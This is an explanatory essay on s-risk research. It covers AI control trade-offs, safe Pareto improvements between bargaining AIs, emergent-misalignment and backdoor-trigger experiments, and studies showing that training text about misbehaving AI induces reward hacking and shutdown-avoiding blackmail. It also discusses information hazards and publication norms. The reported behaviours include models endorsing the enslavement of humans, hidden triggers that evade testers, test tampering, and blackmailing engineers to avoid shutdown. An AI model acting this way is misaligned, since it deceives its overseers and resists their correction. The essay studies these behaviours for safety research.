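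Even if alignment research might raise s-risks, trying to halt it would be an odd response. Gloor points out that AI companies would try to align their systems even if every altruist stopped helping, so it is hard to say whether one more researcher raises or lowers s-risks. The effect is probably smaller than the effect of working directly on s-risks, for example by designing an AI's goals so that a small error cannot turn them into goals that would cause extreme suffering. Someone pessimistic about alignment could still do that work, since some misaligned AIs would be far worse than others.

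DiGiovanni gives a numerical example for AI control, which means restricting what an AI can do in case its goals are bad. Suppose this work makes permanent rule by rogue AIs two percentage points less likely and permanent rule by benevolent humans one point more likely, with the remaining point going almost entirely to outcomes worth zero. If a future run by rogue AIs is worth 0.7 and one run by the humans is worth 2, the work raises expected value by 0.0058. If the humans' future is worth only 0.2, the work lowers it by 0.0122. DiGiovanni made up these numbers, and the units are arbitrary. The example shows that the same work can do good or harm depending on how much the humans' future is worth, but not how likely it is to do harm.

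### Safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) prefers to get around this difficulty by making conflict less harmful without deciding who should win. It proposes to do this through safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies. The standard example is a surrogate goal. CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Caspar Oesterheld with proposing the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Baumann with naming it a year later. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the formal theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

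Suppose one AI looks after a colony of people, and another threatens the colony to get some of the first AI's territory. They usually reach a deal, but 5% of the time bargaining fails and the second AI attacks. The first AI then loses 100 units by its own values, so its expected loss is 5. Before any bargaining starts, the first AI gives itself a new goal of protecting a stack of worthless metal discs. It will give in to threats against the discs exactly as often as to threats against the colony, and on the same terms. If the discs are slightly easier to attack, the second AI does better by threatening them. When bargaining fails, it melts the discs and nobody suffers. This removes the expected loss of 5 without changing the terms of any deal.

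The gain depends on the first AI not becoming bolder. Suppose its rival distrusts the arrangement and still attacks the colony in one out of five bargaining failures. If bargaining fails 5% of the time, the expected loss is 1. If the first AI refuses more demands because it considers itself safe, and bargaining then fails 25% of the time, the expected loss returns to 5.

Other safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) don't need new goals. Two AIs could agree to simulate a war and accept its result, or add a clause to their existing strategies. Suppose one demands half the control over a future AI, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could keep its demand but promise to fight without the device if they still clash and the other has made a similar promise. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni considers these methods unusually robust because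 the parties need not agree on what is fair. The methods also don't raise demands, which could cause more conflict, or lower them, which would make one side easier to exploit.

But if SPIs benefit everyone, it seems any AI clever enough to start a catastrophic war should be clever enough to find them without CLR's help. DiGiovanni concedes most of this and expects AIs to use SPIs by default. The remaining worry is that somebody may rule them out first. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Two AIs might also each commit to demanding 60% of the same resource before either could see what the other had done.

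An AI may have reasons to refuse an SPI even when one remains possible. It might expect its rival to demand more once conflict is less costly, or the two might fail to agree on which SPI to use. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) sets out conditions under which each party would prefer to take part. The result assumes that the parties commit independently, can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances, and don't expect a rival who stays out to bargain harder against them. CLR is now studying what happens when these assumptions fail. It also plans to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, and to ask AI companies to keep SPIs possible. In *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, DiGiovanni (2026) still thinks that future AIs will most likely be better placed to implement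 SPIs than people are today.

This limits what the work can achieve. If AIs have a 90% chance of using SPIs unaided, even perfect work can prevent only a tenth of the harm that SPIs could prevent. That may still be a great deal if the wars would be terrible, but the case for the work depends on a narrow gap in the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet. Implementation robustness is also unsettled, since efforts to promote SPIs might undermine them, a danger that CLR itself is investigating.

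### Experiments on today's models

Researchers can at least measure the effects of the other main research programme at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now. It studies "personas", the characters that a language model can take on. In the best-known experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues, some of them from CLR, gave models extra training that taught them to write insecure computer code without warning the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or behaved deceptively. This "emergent misalignment" appeared in several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

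The broad misalignment did not appear when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not the cause. They also trained models to write insecure code only after a trigger. These models behaved badly only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have missed the problem. Harmless training examples can also cause misalignment. In a later study, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in subjects such as music and architecture.

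These results weaken the argument that s-risks are unlikely because hardly anyone aims at them. Few possible AIs are malicious, but ordinary training might produce one by accident, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes malicious personas as especially concerning for s-risks. Still, the affected models were inconsistent and sometimes behaved well, so their statements that humans should be slaves do not show that they had acquired a lasting goal of enslaving them.

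CLR researchers also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove it afterwards. In a simple test, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. With the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The method also reduced emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that it helped when models learned to cheat on their training tasks.

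CLR has also studied its limits. Prompts similar to the training instruction can bring the unwanted behaviour back, and the wanted behaviour may become weaker. A 2026 refinement trains the model on some clearly safe examples without the instruction, which reduced the return of unwanted behaviour to the level of a model trained only on clean data.

Reducing malicious answers from 20% to 2% with a method like this would not necessarily reduce s-risks by nine-tenths, because future developers may train AI in other ways, a powerful AI may hide its motives, and s-risks from factory farming or human cruelty don't depend on malicious AI. The experiments are good evidence that people can change the dispositions of present models, which is part of what Gloor's case for tractability depends on. They provide very little evidence about how long those dispositions would last in a more powerful system.

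### Risk factors and the danger of backlash

CRS's broader programme depends less on how AI develops. It looks for social conditions that would make many kinds of s-risk more likely, much as a doctor can recommend exercise without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. Ajantaival lists narrow moral concern, sadism or vengefulness among the powerful, incentives to ignore harm, and fanaticism and escalating conflict. Several of these factors together may be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a leader's sadism is more dangerous when the leader also has advanced technology and no opposition. It may therefore be better to keep all the factors at moderate levels than to eliminate one.

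Ajantaival recommends turning these dangers into positive aims, such as wider moral concern and better cooperation. People find it easier to work towards visible, measurable goals than to keep lowering the chance of a distant disaster, and those who don't share CRS's ethics may support the same aims. *How can we reduce s-risks?* (Baumann, 2021) includes more specific projects, such as reducing political polarisation, keeping people with psychopathic or sadistic traits out of power, and extending laws against extortion to new kinds of agent.

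Many of these projects would be worthwhile even if s-risks turned out to be impossible, which is an advantage over research on AI bargaining. But for the same reason, many other people already work on them, so an extra donation to a campaign against polarisation, for example, may do little for s-risks in particular. Gloor adds that better human values will matter in the long run only if humans keep control of the future.

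Broad aims also face some of the problems that affect alignment. Baumann warns that a campaign to widen moral concern could provoke a serious and possibly permanent backlash, and that severe conflict involving altruistic movements is a possible source of s-risks. He therefore leaves out proposals likely to cause great controversy, such as stopping technological progress altogether, and urges campaigners to be patient and look for common ground. Even a successful campaign could have a downside, since it would give more agents a reason to yield to threats against digital minds.

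## Deciding what to discuss in public

Even sound research on s-risks could do harm once people read it. A paper on preventing threats has to describe them, and an essay urging people to take terrible futures seriously might reach someone who draws a violent conclusion. Such dangers are usually called information hazards, a term from Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) for risks that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Even a general idea can be hazardous. Learning that a nuclear bomb is possible, for example, helps anyone who wants to build one. Drawing attention to an idea that is already public can also be dangerous, because an enemy has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, and public alarm shows which are most promising.

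Public writing about s-risks might give a future threatener ideas, add text to AI training data that makes models behave worse, encourage people who would use violence to prevent suffering, or distress readers. Some of this writing, such as a story about a cruel AI, falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard because it isn't true information, but it could still cause harm.

Distress is the easiest of the four to reduce. Bostrom points out that a vivid description can set off mental processes that dry prose about the same event would not. Daniel's *Black Mirror* story made his point memorable, but a writer can explain how conflict leads to suffering without such a scene. Readers will be somewhat less attentive, but the argument will be nearly as strong.

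### Whether a threatener needs the help

Kat Woods, a writer on AI safety, argued for openness about threats in *ASI Already Knows About Torture* (2025). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Woods thinks that threats against simulated beings would fail against most people. A president, for example, would think the threatener was crazy and ignore it. The few philosophers who might take such a threat seriously also have families, careers and reputations, which are easier to threaten.

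Woods adds that a superintelligence would not need our help to invent such threats, because it would be far cleverer than us and would have read the whole internet. The basic idea is also ancient. Religions have long threatened eternal torment, and drug cartels and dictatorships threaten people's relatives. Woods also argues that a small group working in private is unlikely to solve a problem this complex, and would not want the future to depend on the judgement of a few researchers.

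The point about presidents doesn't cover the case that most worries s-risk researchers, in which one AI threatens another that cares about simulated people. The argument that a superintelligence needs no help is much better. If a threatener has a 99% chance of thinking of a threat unaided, publishing the threat can raise that chance by at most one percentage point. But this argument applies better to the general idea of a threat than to detailed research on which threats would work against which targets. Weaker AIs and human criminals might also learn from such research. Even if the work needs many minds, researchers can bring in more people without showing everyone every detail.

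James Faville, an independent s-risk researcher who used to work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), replied in the comments. Faville thought Woods's arguments had merit but were not new, was unsure whether more openness would do good or harm, and would keep caution at roughly its current level. Faville objected more to Woods arguing publicly for less caution, because an author can always publish later but can rarely withdraw what is already public. Public debate may also favour openness unfairly, because the people most worried about a topic are reluctant to explain why in public.

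### The unilateralist's curse

Faville appealed to the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take the same action alone, whoever takes it is likely to be the person who most overestimates its benefits. Suppose ten people have the same draft, publishing it would do harm, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%.

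Requiring unanimous agreement creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken veto can stop a publication that would do good. This can happen even if each person has only a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful draft gets out | Chance that a useful draft stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Six of the ten must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
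| All ten must agree | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

Following the majority works far better than following the boldest or the most worried person. Real groups do worse than the middle row suggests, because people who read the same essays and talk to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes.

Faville recommended discussing doubts privately with people who are more concerned, finding out how widely opinions vary, and perhaps taking the post down in the meantime. Woods replied that many private conversations had produced no convincing counterargument. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an author affected by the unilateralist's curse would also find the counterarguments unconvincing. It would be more informative to know how many well-informed people who had heard Woods's case still wanted the post to stay private.

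### Roko's basilisk

Removing an idea after publication can draw more attention to it. In 2010 a user called Roko argued on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea for several years. The argument, known as "Roko's basilisk", then became one of the best-known things about LessWrong, and people who retold it also described the deletion.

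Removing the post had some logic. Bostrom notes that blackmail works only if the victim knows about the threat, and Roko's argument likewise concerned only people who had heard of the possibility. But the argument is weak, because once the AI exists it gains nothing by punishing people for what they did earlier. Deleting the post made it look more dangerous than it was. Bostrom gives the similar example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

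These cases are a poor guide to how often secrecy fails, because the public never hears about ideas that people successfully kept secret. They are better evidence against conspicuously trying to withdraw an idea that is already public.

### What models learn from stories about bad AI

The worry about training data is that a language model trained mostly on text about treacherous AIs might come to behave like them, even if it learns no new ideas from that text.

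Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this on models at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as tampering with the tests that grade one's code. They trained models on invented documents claiming either that Claude, Anthropic's AI, often does this or that it never does. Neither set of documents included demonstrations of reward hacking. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while the second lowered it to 3.5%. One of the smaller models showed no increase. Realistic safety training afterwards removed the worst effects, including test tampering, but left small traces of others.

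In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained small models from scratch so they could control what the models read. They gave each model thousands of situations with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the new model loyal to the old one. The documents they added to the training text made up about 1% of it and covered only some of the situations.

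| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text, plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The third row supports the worry most strongly, because models trained on little text about AI behaved better. However, the filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of warnings. Adding documents about misbehaviour made only a modest difference, and none in situations the documents hadn't covered. After standard safety training, the model trained on them even made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text, although some of the harm lasted when the researchers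 added such documents late in training. The test was also simple, since the models only chose between two written options, and choosing the worse one is very different from carrying it out.

There is similar evidence from a more capable model. In an earlier test, Claude models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training had not prepared the models for such situations, so they acted on expectations about AI most likely learned from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

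Most of the change that Hu and colleagues saw came within the first 59 million tokens, or word fragments, which is about 44 million words, or nearly 15,000 essays of 3,000 words each. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post about the experiment, observes that a small group of authors could not plausibly write that much about one danger. It concludes that most discussion can stay public, but advises privacy for dangers that are new, hard to spot without special knowledge, or especially horrific. Some s-risk scenarios might meet all three conditions. The post also suggests further experiments on s-risks, because researchers have kept many of their most worrying scenarios out of the training data. It might take fewer documents to influence a model with an obscure idea than with reward hacking, which models already know about.

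Published solutions could reach the models too, and the experiments suggest that good examples have more effect than bad ones. Many of the helpful documents that Tice and colleagues used showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. An author could describe AIs that settle a dispute without threats, perhaps with a safe Pareto improvement. But a few essays, whether hopeful or frightening, may be too small a share of the training data to have much effect.

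Reassuring text has other limits. For *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, hoping that learning to cheat on coding problems would not then make it malicious in other ways. The model became more widely misaligned anyway. Tice and colleagues also failed to prevent emergent misalignment with their documents about good AIs.

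AI companies can deal with this much better than essayists can, since they can filter the training text or add thousands of better examples. Authors can still take easy precautions, such as asking a forum to show a post only to logged-in users. Not writing an ordinary discussion of s-risks would protect the models very little.

### Violence and the 2019 guidelines

Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, and who expects the future to be full of such suffering, might decide that human extinction would be good and try to bring it about. Other views can lead to similar conclusions. A person who thinks everything depends on preventing extinction might excuse a murder that seemed to make extinction less likely.

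In 2019, effective altruists with different views of the future wrote two sets of guidelines that addressed this danger, each referring to the other. One set, Nick Beckstead's *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, was endorsed by 80,000 Hours, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Bostrom and MacAskill, among others. Beckstead asked longtermist organisations to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still create terrible suffering. He also asked them to state when an argument assumed that future lives would be good on average, or that it was very important for many future generations to exist. Where it suited the audience, they should discuss ways to prevent astronomical suffering. If cooperation conflicted with promoting the truth, he wanted them to choose the truth.

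The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), from which CLR grew, wrote the other set of guidelines for people focused on suffering. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) argued that following the guidelines would greatly help people with different values and so bring large gains from cooperation. EAF encouraged writers to include some of the best arguments against their own positions. It also generally recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without discussing how the future could be bad overall.

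Both organisations firmly opposed violence. Beckstead's document rules out clear and severe cases, such as robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a good cause, whatever the supposed benefit to the far future. People who commit or advocate such acts are not welcome in the community, and Beckstead urged readers to report them. This response is more targeted than avoiding the subject of s-risks, because a person can reach violent conclusions alone and would miss the arguments against them if others avoided the subject.

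In the comments on *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, a reader complained that the bargain was one-sided. The reader argued that people who care about both happiness and suffering should already want to prevent terrible futures, so they give up little by mentioning them. Suffering-focused writers, by contrast, had to weaken the case for their own values, apparently in return for grants. EAF replied that the requests in the two documents were fairly similar, that balanced arguments would persuade more people in effective altruism, and that most of the people it had consulted approved. It promised to review the guidelines at the end of the year.

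The complaint is only partly fair. Beckstead did ask longtermists to admit a disputed moral assumption, that creating future generations has high value. But EAF's advice to avoid discussing whether the future could be bad overall had a drawback that balanced arguments don't. The importance of s-risks depends partly on that question, and readers can't weigh arguments that authors leave out.

Both documents were also private at first. Beckstead's was not meant for publication, and EAF asked readers to check before sharing its own. Knutsson (2019) criticised what he saw as a wider pattern of opaque and one-sided behaviour among effective altruists. But EAF did publish its guidelines. This matters because readers who don't know about such an agreement may mistake an author's restraint for optimism.

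### The price of unpublished research

Secrecy also makes research harder to trust. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says that much of its work on "strategic readiness" is not public. That work examines when CLR's projects would reduce s-risks and when they might backfire, which a sceptical donor needs to know. CLR has published a summary of its ideas about robustness, but outsiders can't check the rest.

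Scenarios found by searching for the worst possible outcome especially need hostile readers, and they get few if they are kept private. Colleagues who share an assumption may all miss an error that a stranger would notice at once. Donors should therefore give an unpublished argument less weight than an equally impressive published one, even if the researchers are honest and have good reasons for keeping it private.

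Researchers can choose something between complete openness and silence. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* lists sharing only part of the information and changing how it is presented among the options. For research on biological dangers, *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* proposes a trusted adviser whom newcomers can text for advice, and an online forum with controlled access. CLR could similarly let a few independent critics read its private work and publish their verdict without the sensitive details. Some of these critics would need to doubt that s-risks deserve priority, or the review would repeat CLR's own assumptions.

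### Questions to ask before publishing

1. Who could the text harm, and how? A warning to readers will not stop a threatener, and a login page will not comfort someone in distress.
2. What does it add to what is already easy to find? "Powerful AIs might make threats" adds almost nothing. A comparison of which threats work best might add a good deal.
3. Can the argument do without the dangerous detail? If so, leave it out.
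4. How many well-informed people would hold it back after hearing the case for publishing? Ask some who are more worried than you are, and give weight to their number as well as their arguments.
5. Who will be unable to check or improve the work if it stays private? If the answer includes the people whose money or help it needs, find critics who can read it in confidence.
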